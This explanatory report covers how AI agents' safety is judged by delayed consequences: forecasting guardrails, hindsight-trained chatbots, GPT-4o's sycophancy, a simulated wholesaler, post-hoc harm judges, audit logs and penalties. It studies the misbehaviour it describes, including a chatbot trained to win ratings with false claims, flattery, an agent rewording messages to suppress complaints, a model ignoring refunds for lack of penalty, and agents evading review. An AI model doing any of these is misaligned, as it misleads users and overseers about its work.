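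Another test replaced the forecast with the observed result of running the proposed act in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score hardly changed, at 84.7, but Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Running the act this way verifies only what that act does, so the agent can still go wrong afterwards.

JANUS offers the best evidence that forecasts of later events help. Averaged over three benchmarks, VANGUARD allowed 7.2% of unsafe outcomes with its own forecasts, 12.3% when Xiong and colleagues removed the forecasts, and 5.2% when they supplied a summary of what actually happened next. The 12.3% figure may exaggerate the benefit of forecasts, because VANGUARD had learned to judge with a summary but had none in this test. A version that never learned to forecast allowed 14.9%. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

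### How far the results conflict

The papers conflict less than their titles and headline numbers suggest. They all find that a guardrail that can block actions reduces recorded violations in digital tasks, but they disagree about its drawbacks.

SafePred's large gain in completed work may be partly due to the agents used. GPT-4o completed only 22 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks on its own, so advice from the stronger Qwen3-Max could help it complete many more. Zhao and colleagues used newer agents, which already scored between 84 and 90 for completion on digital workflows and mostly received forecasts from a copy of themselves. Their study used SafePred's prediction method but didn't test VANGUARD, so its results don't refute the claim that training a predictor helps.

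The measures also differ. SafePred's compliance rate classifies each task as compliant or not, HarnessAudit deducts points for each violation, and the JANUS tests count successful attacks and unsafe outcomes. Many of the attacks are hostile instructions that the agent has already read. Detecting them is valuable but requires little foresight.

Lin and colleagues tested SafePred on other benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, where risk builds up over several steps, it flagged only 37.0% of the unsafe runs and intervened before the first hazardous act in 25.8%. DreamGuard reached 96.3% on both measures. However, Lin and colleagues had trained DreamGuard on other runs from SafetyDrift, and the percentages suggest the test contained only about thirty unsafe runs. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, DreamGuard intervened early in 34.8% of unsafe runs.

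An early warning is more useful when the gate can't block the final step, such as a failure to pay. If the gate can block that step, such as a public link to an internal file, it doesn't need to stop the agent from finding the file, which may be part of the agent's job.

### Harms beyond the horizon

A horizon of a few acts may cover very little time. If the kettle shop's agent handles one message a minute for ten hours a day, its fifth act after promising the refund comes five minutes later, but the refund isn't due for seven days, or about 4,200 messages. The tests of recall also score one recorded act at a time, so even with a horizon of 4,200 acts they would have no entry for a missed payment.

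SafePred's long-term statement doesn't cover a fixed number of steps, but it mainly concerns the rest of the current task. The agent's task ends when it has answered the customer, before the bank charges her the overdraft fee on 14 March.

A general-purpose model can still warn about some distant harms, because people have written about them. It can predict that auditors will want the logs without simulating a year of company business. It is less likely to predict a harm that nobody has recognised, such as the damage from hydrogenated oil when it first went on sale. VANGUARD's training has the same limit, because it learned from fictional continuations generated by language models. To forecast slow harms that people don't yet understand, a predictor would need records of how similar acts turned out months or years later, and neither SafePred nor JANUS used any.

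## Training on judgements made after the outcome

A guardrail uses information about consequences to stop an act. Developers can also use this information in training, so that a model proposes fewer acts that need stopping. This requires judgements of how acts turned out, but the usual training method collects judgements before the outcomes are known.

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two replies from a chatbot and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher with it. Some versions skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

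RLHF is well suited to limericks because the rater can read the whole limerick before judging it. But if a chatbot has just advised her to buy a particular television, she can't yet tell whether the advice was good. Her rating includes a prediction of how well the television will suit her, based on what the chatbot told her. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic.

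### Foresight and hindsight values

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two definitions. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s the facts about the world (such as the television's resolution) and θ her preferences. U(s, z, θ) is the benefit she can expect if the facts are s and she acts on her state of mind z. Then

foresight value = E[U(s, z, θ)], with s drawn from b(z)

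hindsight value = E[U(s, z, θ)], with s drawn from W

where b(z) is what the customer believes after the conversation and W is what a simulator of the world predicts. The chatbot can change b(z) by talking to her. It can't change W as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Both values still depend on z, because her beliefs determine whether she buys.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a one in five chance that a certain cheap set has it. The right television is worth 1 to her, the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot tells her that the set has 8K, she becomes 90% sure and buys it. The foresight value, based on her belief, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average hindsight value, based on the actual odds, is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot admits that the resolution is uncertain, she buys nothing and both values are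 0. Training on foresight values therefore rewards the false claim, while training on hindsight values rewards the honest answer.

A rater gives a hindsight judgement after seeing the outcome or a simulation of it. In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a real or simulated customer decides what to buy after each conversation with a chatbot. A language model then simulates what happens next, and the rater compares the chatbots after seeing the simulation.

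They also prove that watching for longer brings a rater's choices closer to those she would make if she saw everything. The proof assumes that the benefit at each step lies between fixed limits r_min and r_max, and that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1. It also assumes that the rater chooses between two outcomes with a probability that depends, in a standard way, on how much better one is than the other. If she sees N steps, the part she doesn't see can change the difference between the two outcomes by at most

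γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. It can shrink slowly. With one step per day, γ = 0.99 and benefits between −1 and 1, the unseen part could still change the difference by 80 after 90 days. After 1,000 days the limit is below 0.01. But with that discount, a kettle that burns somebody in its eighth year counts for less than a hundred-billionth of one that burns her today. The guarantee covers distant harms mainly by giving them almost no weight, which is no help to someone applying a norm against causing injury within ten years.

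The theorem covers only the error from stopping too early. It doesn't limit the error from a simulator that predicts the wrong outcomes.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop with three products. The chatbot could see a table listing each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about them. She required one feature, such as 8K resolution. Her utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product without that feature. If she bought a product with it, her utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so overpaying lowered it.

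The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, its simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, average utility rose to 0.18. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although the table didn't list its resolution. The hindsight-trained chatbot correctly recommended one at $1,438.

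The human study used Llama-3-8B. Each of 200 participants talked to one of the two chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret |
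|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Anyone comparing the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found them about equally good.

These are large differences, but the delay in this experiment is artificial. The television's resolution was already in the product table when the chatbot misstated it, so the false claim was a hidden breach of an honesty norm. A checker with the table could have caught it immediately, and a developer could have trained the chatbot on that check without simulating any purchases. The study shows that people rate advice more accurately once they learn a fact that the adviser hid from them. It doesn't test outcomes that depend on later events, such as a television failing in its second year. The participants also spent only about five minutes on an imaginary purchase,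 and the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance.

### What an inaccurate simulator can and can't do

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even though they will often be wrong. They reason that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting the outcomes. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with Llama-2-7B, the model they were training. Average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

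The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover harm that a chatbot does without misleading anyone. Suppose two television models both have 8K, but 40% of the cheaper sets fail in their second year. If the simulator has no information about failures, it will predict that buyers of either model are satisfied. The chatbot will learn to honestly recommend the cheaper one every time, and two in five customers will end up with a broken television. More generally, training favours whatever advice the simulator most overrates. The weaker simulator did well here partly because it had only the easy task of working out whether a product had a feature.

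The definitions also assume that the customer's preferences stay fixed, but a chatbot may be able to change the standard by which she judges the outcome. For example, if a chatbot persuades the man who skipped his sister's birthday dinner that she is unreasonable, and she then stops calling, he may take her silence as further proof and rate the advice highly in hindsight.

People who see only one step of the outcome can still miss harms when they rate a chatbot in hindsight. In most of the experiments, the customer learned about the product she had bought but not about the others. In one case Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only a $950 model qualified, although a $770 one did too. She got the racks she wanted and never discovered the cheaper machine, so she couldn't penalise the omission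 in her hindsight rating. Liang and colleagues also ran a version that revealed everything, but real customers seldom get that much information. They also acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may be too simple for processes with many stages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of a similar fault in ChatGPT, which by its own count 500 million people were using each week. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

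The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after a reply. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy is most likely when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, as happens with these ratings.

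Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

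This was the fault Liang and colleagues describe. Users' immediate approval was a poor guide to whether a reply was good for them. But the episode provides little evidence about delayed harm. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days, long before anyone could have measured an effect on users' friendships or decisions. The flattery was visible in the replies, and a test of how often the model sided with users would probably have caught it before release.

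OpenAI's response addressed both the outcome and the conduct. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good. In August 2025, it reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was still improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

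In the change it documents most precisely, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score, rather than long-term outcomes, as a reward in training (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early measurements on real traffic, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The score measures the reply, not what happens to the user afterwards, so OpenAI in effect substituted a conduct norm for the outcome. This is sensible as long as flattery is the main way that replies cause delayed harm.

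### Ninety days in a simulated wholesale business

Researchers need an environment that keeps running after the act to study consequences that actually arrive later. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built one called SMB Bench, in which a model spends 90 days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. Each morning the model starts a fresh conversation with only its own notes and the business records. It checks suppliers' offers, places orders and then lets the day run.

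The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. If it delivers less than a restaurant or caterer ordered, it breaks an agreement that day and pays a small penalty. In many of the tests, it also loses sales later, because the customer starts ordering less. If deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, the wholesaler eventually loses two thirds of that customer's business. The model can prevent this by switching on a protection that buys the missing goods locally each morning, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

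Evidence about walk-in shoppers is harder to interpret. If a shelf is empty for eight of the shop's sixteen opening hours, and the shop records sales of 9 kg of potatoes, shoppers probably wanted about 18 kg. So when a model orders too little, the sales records suggest that it ordered enough.

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models for a total of 859 scored quarters. Only three, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and none came within $3,000 a quarter of a program that encoded wholesalers' usual practices.

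### Noticing a delayed effect and acting on it

For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues searched the notes and reasoning from the 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of these quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that falling orders were connected with its own earlier shortfalls. In 12 of those 69 (3.7% of all 323), it also extended protection to all six customers within three days of writing this.

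Most failures came before any diagnosis, but the response was prompt and complete in only about one in six of the 69 quarters with a correct diagnosis. Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 quarters but didn't act within three days in any of them. On day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand, and it didn't switch on protection until day 71.

The 3.7% measures how often models changed course in response to evidence, so it doesn't imply that they neglected customers in the other 96.3% of quarters. A model that protected all six customers from the first morning had no further protection to add and few shortfalls to notice. Gemini 4 Argon had protected every customer by day 14, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly done so. The figure may also miss some diagnoses, because companies often publish only summaries of their models' reasoning. In 91 cases where GPT-6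 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol explained in its notes why it had held back an order, the published summary omitted the explanation.

The same gap appeared in routine stocking, where the models often identified the right action but didn't take it. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had sold out on seven consecutive days and planned a modest increase, but it kept ordering far less than suppliers offered and ran out on nine of the next ten days. When Bansal and colleagues replayed such episodes with orders that matched the models' notes, the business did better by 1.3% to 2.7% of quarterly sales.

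In one of its quarters, Gemini 4 Argon responded well. On day 2 it protected two of its six customers. On day 10 it compared the two groups and found that the protected customers were ordering as much as ever, while the others' orders had fallen by about half. It protected the other four that morning. Leaving them unprotected until then had given the model a comparison group, but it had also harmed those customers.

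A checker that read only the notes would overrate Grok 4.7, whose diagnosis was often correct. Reading only the actions can also mislead. Claude Fable 5.1 increased its protection in quarters when shortfalls drove customers away, but it made larger increases in ordinary quarters, so the increase is poor evidence that it had noticed the effect. To establish that an agent responded to a delayed consequence, the checker needs to see a diagnosis followed by an action, and preferably a similar case without that consequence.

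### Training from archived mornings

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B to do better. They took recorded quarters from stronger models and restored the simulated business to its exact state on a morning between day 60 and day 85. Qwen then played out the rest of the quarter four times. All four attempts began with the same stock, debts and customers, and faced the same random events as the original quarter, so any difference in profit came from decisions after that morning.

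An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original quarter and 0 otherwise. Training strengthened or weakened each attempt's decisions in proportion to

(R − m) / m

where R is the attempt's reward and m is the average of the four. If one attempt succeeds, m is 0.25, so the success counts +3 and each failure −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that morning. Training used only 16 mornings, and half of them produced a mixture of successes and failures.

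They tested the result on a business that Qwen had never run, for 12 quarters with the training and 12 without it.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times protection was withdrawn, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model more consistent but not noticeably more perceptive. In its worst quarter, the untrained model misread one customer's normal onion order, withdrew protection 31 times in two days and lost much of its customers' trade. The trained model seldom reversed itself like this. The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance.

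However, both versions of the model were told in their instructions that the best buyers protect every customer from the first morning and seldom stop, so neither had to discover that customers needed protecting. The researchers had worked out that rule from other businesses' records. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on outcomes can make a model follow good advice more consistently, but not that it teaches a model to find delayed effects itself.

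Keeping the commitment was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency local purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 90% of the trained model's emergency spending went on goods it could have ordered from wholesalers on credit. It usually held less than a day's stock, although suppliers took longer than that to deliver. In five of the 12 quarters it ran so short of cash that some of the protection failed. An agent can therefore accept that it must not let customers down and still let them down, because it hasn't made the earlier decisions needed to keep its word.

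### When the real outcome comes too late

Training on outcomes was practical here because a simulated month passes quickly. With a real wholesaler, each round of training could take up to 30 days, the researchers could not restart from the same morning four times, and every failed attempt would lose real customers. If an effect took two years to appear, a developer would be training its current model on the results of an older model it had probably withdrawn.

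Bansal and colleagues first tried rewarding an early indicator, a measurement available soon after the act that usually goes with a good outcome, instead of waiting for the outcome itself. They scored the model's onion orders each morning, allowing for demand hidden by empty shelves. The daily score rose in training, but the business's value over 90 days fell. Onions share lorries, storage space and cash with everything else, so orders that looked good for onions caused problems elsewhere. In some early versions, the warehouse had to refuse as many as 306 cases in a quarter.

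A later indicator isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find it useful. Returning after a month is better evidence of this than a thumbs-up after a minute, but Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, so flattery could also raise return rates. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also reported early measurements of emotional reliance in live use, which would help to distinguish users who return because the advice was good from those who can't manage without the chatbot.

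An indicator can also stop working once a developer trains on it, just as the warning sign in the refund messages does if the agent learns to omit it. The retailer receives 258 complaints a year, 160 of them about the 200 refunds it fails to pay on time. Suppose the retailer rewards the agent for reducing complaints. If the agent gets half of those refunds paid on time, complaints fall to 179. If the agent instead words its messages so that customers with unpaid refunds are half as likely to complain, complaints fall to 178. The second approach earns a slightly better reward but leaves all 200 customers without their money.

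The retailer can avoid this by training on its bank records, which settle nearly every case within days of the deadline. No such record shows whether advice about a marriage helped. A developer that uses an early indicator for such advice can follow a sample of users for years and check whether the indicator still predicts how they fare. The developer would have to repeat the check for each new model, because a model trained on the indicator may have learned to raise it without helping anyone.

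## What review after the fact can recover

Training on outcomes changes what a model does next, but people also want things such as an explanation of a past outcome, compensation for it or someone to hold responsible. A retrospective review examines past conduct using records and later outcomes. It can detect a breach, attribute the harm to an earlier act, guide repair, deter other breaches and improve the rules. Each of these depends on something surviving until the review.

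| Purpose | What must survive | What a review can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent's record, the changed environment and a copy of how it was before | Traces that nobody recorded or that someone has overwritten |
| Attribution | Dated evidence of who did what, and of other possible causes | The course that events would have taken without the act |
| Repair | A backup, or a victim whom money or help can still reach | Lost time, secrets that people have already read, lives |
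| Deterrence | A responsible party who can still pay or change | The chance to prevent this breach |
| Better rules | Evidence of why the existing checks missed the breach | Protection for the people it has already harmed |

### Finding what happened

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. Any investigation or repair by OpenAI therefore started about two months late, and the government waited roughly another month for the company's report. Even an obvious breach can go unnoticed if nobody is looking, so the late discovery doesn't show that the access looked compliant in June.

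The harms a reviewer finds also depend on what it examines. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had language models look for harm after AI agents had finished their tasks. One judge read the record of the agent's instructions, actions and final message. Another couldn't see the record but had tools for inspecting the files or web pages the agent had left behind. Both used the same model and definition of harm. The table shows how many confirmed harms they found.

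| Tasks | Confirmed harms | Found from the record | Found from the environment | Found by either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 |

In the file and browser tasks together, the record alone revealed 53% of the harms, and the two judges together found 94%. On OS-Harm, the desktop benchmark that Chen and colleagues also used, the figures were 67% and 77%. Setia and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails slides to the group its user named. The record looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company, which only someone who looks up its members will see. The environment judge missed some harms that the record revealed, mostly cases in which the agent went along with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged.

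These percentages depend on how the researchers decided which harms were real, and they exclude any harms the labelling missed. For the file and browser tasks, the researchers ran a separate check that inspected the environment with administrator access and ignored both judges' verdicts. That check could confirm only harms that leave a mark on the environment, which are the ones an environment judge is best placed to find. For OS-Harm, people had labelled the agents' recorded runs, so the labels may omit damage that the recordings didn't show. This difference in labelling probably explains some of the gap between the 41-point and 10-point gains.

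Using both judges also increased false alarms on OS-Harm from 6 to 15 in 86 harmless runs. Giving one judge both sources worked less well than using two separate judges. On OS-Harm the combined judge found 69% of the harms, and it made about half as many tool calls as the judge that saw only the environment. It apparently checked less for itself once it had an account of what had happened.

Two of the harms that both separate judges missed show that a review needs to inspect the environment later and compare it with a copy from before the task. In one, an agent had installed a program to record keystrokes, but the program hadn't taken effect when the environment judge looked, so only a later inspection could have found its effect. In the other, the agent had deleted some documents. The environment judge had no earlier copy of the folder, so it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one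 that had never existed.

### Tracing a harm to an act

Finding damage doesn't establish who caused it. In one of the file tasks, a network settings file contained malicious entries, and the researchers' check counted them as the agent's work. Setia and colleagues concede that the entries may have been there before the agent started.

The usual way to attribute a harm is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the act. Suppose that on 14 March the customer with the cracked kettle had $20 in her account when a $50 bill fell due. With the $40 refund she would have had $60 and avoided an overdraft fee, so the fee is attributable to the shop's failure to pay. If the bill had been $70, she would have overdrawn the account even with the refund.

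The comparison can fail when several wrongs contribute to one harm, as with the twelve broken promises that drove customers away. Suppose the bill was $100, and a friend had also failed to repay the customer $45. She would have had $60 if only the shop had paid her and $65 if only the friend had, so neither payment alone would have covered the bill. The shop and the friend can each truthfully claim that their own payment would not have prevented the fee, even though she would have had $105 and avoided it if both had paid.

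Some lawyers handle such cases by asking whether an act was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. A $20 balance, a $100 bill and a missing refund were enough to overdraw the account whatever the friend did. The balance and the bill alone were not enough, because the friend might have paid. The shop's failure therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the friend's.

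Bansal and colleagues could restart their simulated wholesaler from the same morning and see what a different decision would have led to. A reviewer can't replay the events of March, so she has to reconstruct the alternative from bank statements, bills and logs, and her account is only as good as those records.

### When the logs are incomplete

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reviewer must establish to reach a defensible verdict about an AI agent: the action, its circumstances, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The paper also proves that a single missing field can make a policy impossible to check. For example, a company might require a person to approve every email that contains customer data. If its log has the recipient, time and text of each email but no field for approvals,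 and no other evidence of approval survives, a reviewer can't tell compliance from violation, however many emails the log contains. Waiting can settle an unfinished record, but it won't help here because any approval would already have happened, and nobody recorded it.

The record of who was responsible is especially easy to lose. A user may instruct an agent that passes the task to a second agent. The second agent then runs a third party's program, which calls an outside service. If the log contains only the last call, the reviewer can see who carried out the act but not who asked for it.

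Some of this information can survive without a log if the developers prepare for it. *Auditable Agents* reports experiments with a method from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Each agent has a secret key that makes it slightly more likely to choose some words and slightly less likely to choose others, by amounts too small for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds all the keys later measures how well each stretch of the final text matches each key and looks for the points where the best match changes.

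In tests with four to six agents working together, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. A harder test used transcripts of failed runs with every agent's name removed. Agent-level accuracy was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods. An investigator who relied on the method to assign blame on such transcripts would still usually blame the wrong agent.

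The method also requires every agent to add the signal honestly as it writes, so it doesn't work on old text and is unreliable with an agent that evades review. It identifies who wrote a passage but doesn't establish whether the passage caused harm, and it can't detect an omission such as an unpaid refund.

Keeping a good record seems much easier than doing without one. *Auditable Agents* describes a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of the call, so that later changes to the record can be detected. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, but its records only partly covered the chain of people and programs behind each act.

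### Judging care without knowing the outcome

A reviewer with perfect records can still judge unfairly, because she usually knows how things turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of that knowledge in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had occurred.

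In Fischhoff's experiments, people rated an ending as more probable if they believed it had happened. They also saw different parts of the description as relevant depending on which ending they had heard. When he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, their estimates were still biased towards it, so telling people to ignore the outcome is a weak safeguard.

In the large retailer's case, a reviewer who knows that a refund went unpaid may see the mention of a manager's signature as a glaring warning. Yet 88% of the promises with that mention were kept on time. A fairer procedure would have her judge care before she learns the outcome:

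1. Someone else gathers everything the generator knew or could reasonably have found out when it acted, and removes all later information.
2. That person mixes the case with similar ones that ended well, since a reviewer who sees only failures will know that something went wrong.
3. The reviewer writes down what could have gone wrong, how likely it was and what precautions were reasonable, and gives her verdict on care.
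4. She then learns the outcome and considers what caused it and how to repair it.
5. She may change her verdict on care only if she can identify a fact that the generator could have discovered at the time.

The person who prepares the file knows the outcome and may include too many warning signs, so the retailer should decide in advance which documents go into every file. A language model could act as the reviewer, since it's easy to leave the outcome out of its prompt, but it may have learned the outcome of a famous case in training. The procedure is only for conduct norms, not for deciding whether the shop kept its promise.

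### Repairing the damage

A harm can sometimes be repaired without deciding who was at fault. The kettle shop can pay the customer her $40 and reimburse the bank's fee while its staff are still arguing about who forgot. An agent that made a mistake on a computer may be able to fix it itself.

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents repair harm after it occurs. They built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that each begin after something has gone wrong. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of confidential employee information in a public channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It deletes the message, checks who still has access to the file, shares the file in the right channel and explains the mistake. The agent can't undo the harm if a colleague has already read the salaries.

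Li and colleagues collected 1,130 human comparisons between pairs of written recovery plans. People generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones, but in settings such as mental health support, they gave more weight to good communication and to consulting the person affected. The researchers then trained a small model on these preferences. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans, the small model chose one, and the agent carried it out. According to a statistical model fitted to human judgements, people would prefer the result to the unaided agent's about 67% of the time.

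That figure compares two attempts at repair, so it doesn't measure how often either one undid the harm. In the tasks, someone has also already detected the problem, which may be the hardest part when a breach is hidden. On the 130 pairs of plans that two people rated, their agreement about which plan was better was only a little above chance (κ = 0.15). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, which seems plausible, but careless or confused ratings would also produce low agreement. If values do differ that much, an agent should probably ask the victim what she wants before it chooses a remedy.

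### Penalties that arrive late

A penalty deters a breach if the person considering it expects to lose more than she gains. Let G be the gain, p the probability of detection, F the penalty, t the number of years before she has to pay it, and r the yearly rate at which she discounts later losses. If she cares only about money, the penalty deters her when

p × F / (1 + r)^t > G

Suppose a builder saves $600 by leaving out a damp-proof membrane, and the owner has a 30% chance of ever finding out. If the builder had to pay at once, a penalty above $2,000 would deter him. If discovery takes four years and he discounts at 10% a year, the penalty has to exceed about $2,930. If his firm also has a 25% chance of having closed by then, leaving nobody to pay, the penalty has to exceed about $3,900, so no fine would deter a firm that could never pay more than $3,000.

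If an inspector visits before the concrete is poured and catches 90% of missing membranes, an immediate penalty of $670 would be enough. For hidden breaches, earlier detection can therefore be more effective than larger fines. With a broken promise, the wait until the deadline is unavoidable, but checking promptly afterwards still helps.

When an AI agent commits the breach, fining it is pointless because it has no money, and nobody has shown that switching it off works as a punishment. A court or regulator can instead penalise the company that deployed the agent, the developer that trained it, or a user who told it to do something wrong. Penalties do most good when they fall on whoever could have prevented the breach at a reasonable cost. If a shop gave its agent no way to make payments, the shop could have prevented the breach by providing one. If the model regularly fails to do what it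 promised despite having the tools, the developer is better placed to fix the problem. Often both could have done something, and a court would have to divide the responsibility.

Developers can also retrain a model after a breach, which can change the model's behaviour whether or not it anticipates punishment. The prospect of a penalty may influence some models more directly. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5 ignored refund emails after reasoning that there was no clear penalty.

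Penalties also give companies a reason to keep poor records, since regulators can't easily punish violations they can't find. A separate duty to keep logs reduces this temptation. An inspector can check today whether the logs exist, even if the harm they might help explain is years away.

### Turning a failure into a better rule

A review can help prevent the next breach even if it comes too late to repair the last one or punish anyone. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) examined 22 failures over about eight weeks in a single AI personal assistant, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its user messages and digests. All were silent failures, in which the assistant went wrong while its automatic checks reported no problem. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, but a person reading the assistant's output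 discovered about 70% of the failures.

In one case, a fault filled a store of notes with error messages. A language model that was supposed to summarise the notes turned the errors into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it to the user. In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk were failing because the operating system denied access. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal. A reviewer who finds no evidence therefore has to check whether her tools could have detected any.

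Wu went back over 15 of the incidents and asked what the system's audit could have done.

| Question about each incident | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Could the audit as it stood have fully prevented it? | 0 |
| Could that audit have given a partial warning? | 2 |
| Do the guards added afterwards block at least half of that class of failure? | 13 |

The audit caught none of the 15 silent failures in time, which is unsurprising because a problem caught in time would not have become a silent failure. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many problems the audit prevented overall. A more informative finding is that 12 of the failures involved something nobody had thought to check.

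The figure of 13 also calls for caution, because it is the operators' rating of their own guards, not a count of failures the guards stopped. The operators were Wu and Claude, which also helped write the paper, and no independent person classified the incidents. The study covers one system for two months and can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Wu's account of which lessons lasted is more useful than either number. Two days after the operators fixed a missing line of code in one place, the same mistake appeared in eight others. Writing the lesson down as a general rule helped only when somebody remembered it. When the operators turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole system, Wu recorded no repeat of the mistake by the end of the study, though little time had passed.

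New checks can fail silently too. For months, 67 of the system's checks ran empty code and passed every time. The operators discovered this while testing another new check, which failed to report the fault it was meant to catch when they deliberately introduced it. They now test every new check this way. One added safeguard, a program for keeping the system's settings consistent, itself led to three incidents.

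### What EU law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this review compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

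A six-month minimum for keeping logs is short when harms appear slowly. A hiring system might unfairly reject older applicants for a year before anyone compared the figures, and a provider that kept logs for only six months would by then have deleted half the evidence. The wording about the system's purpose may require the provider to keep logs longer, but it doesn't specify how long, so the provider has to work that out.

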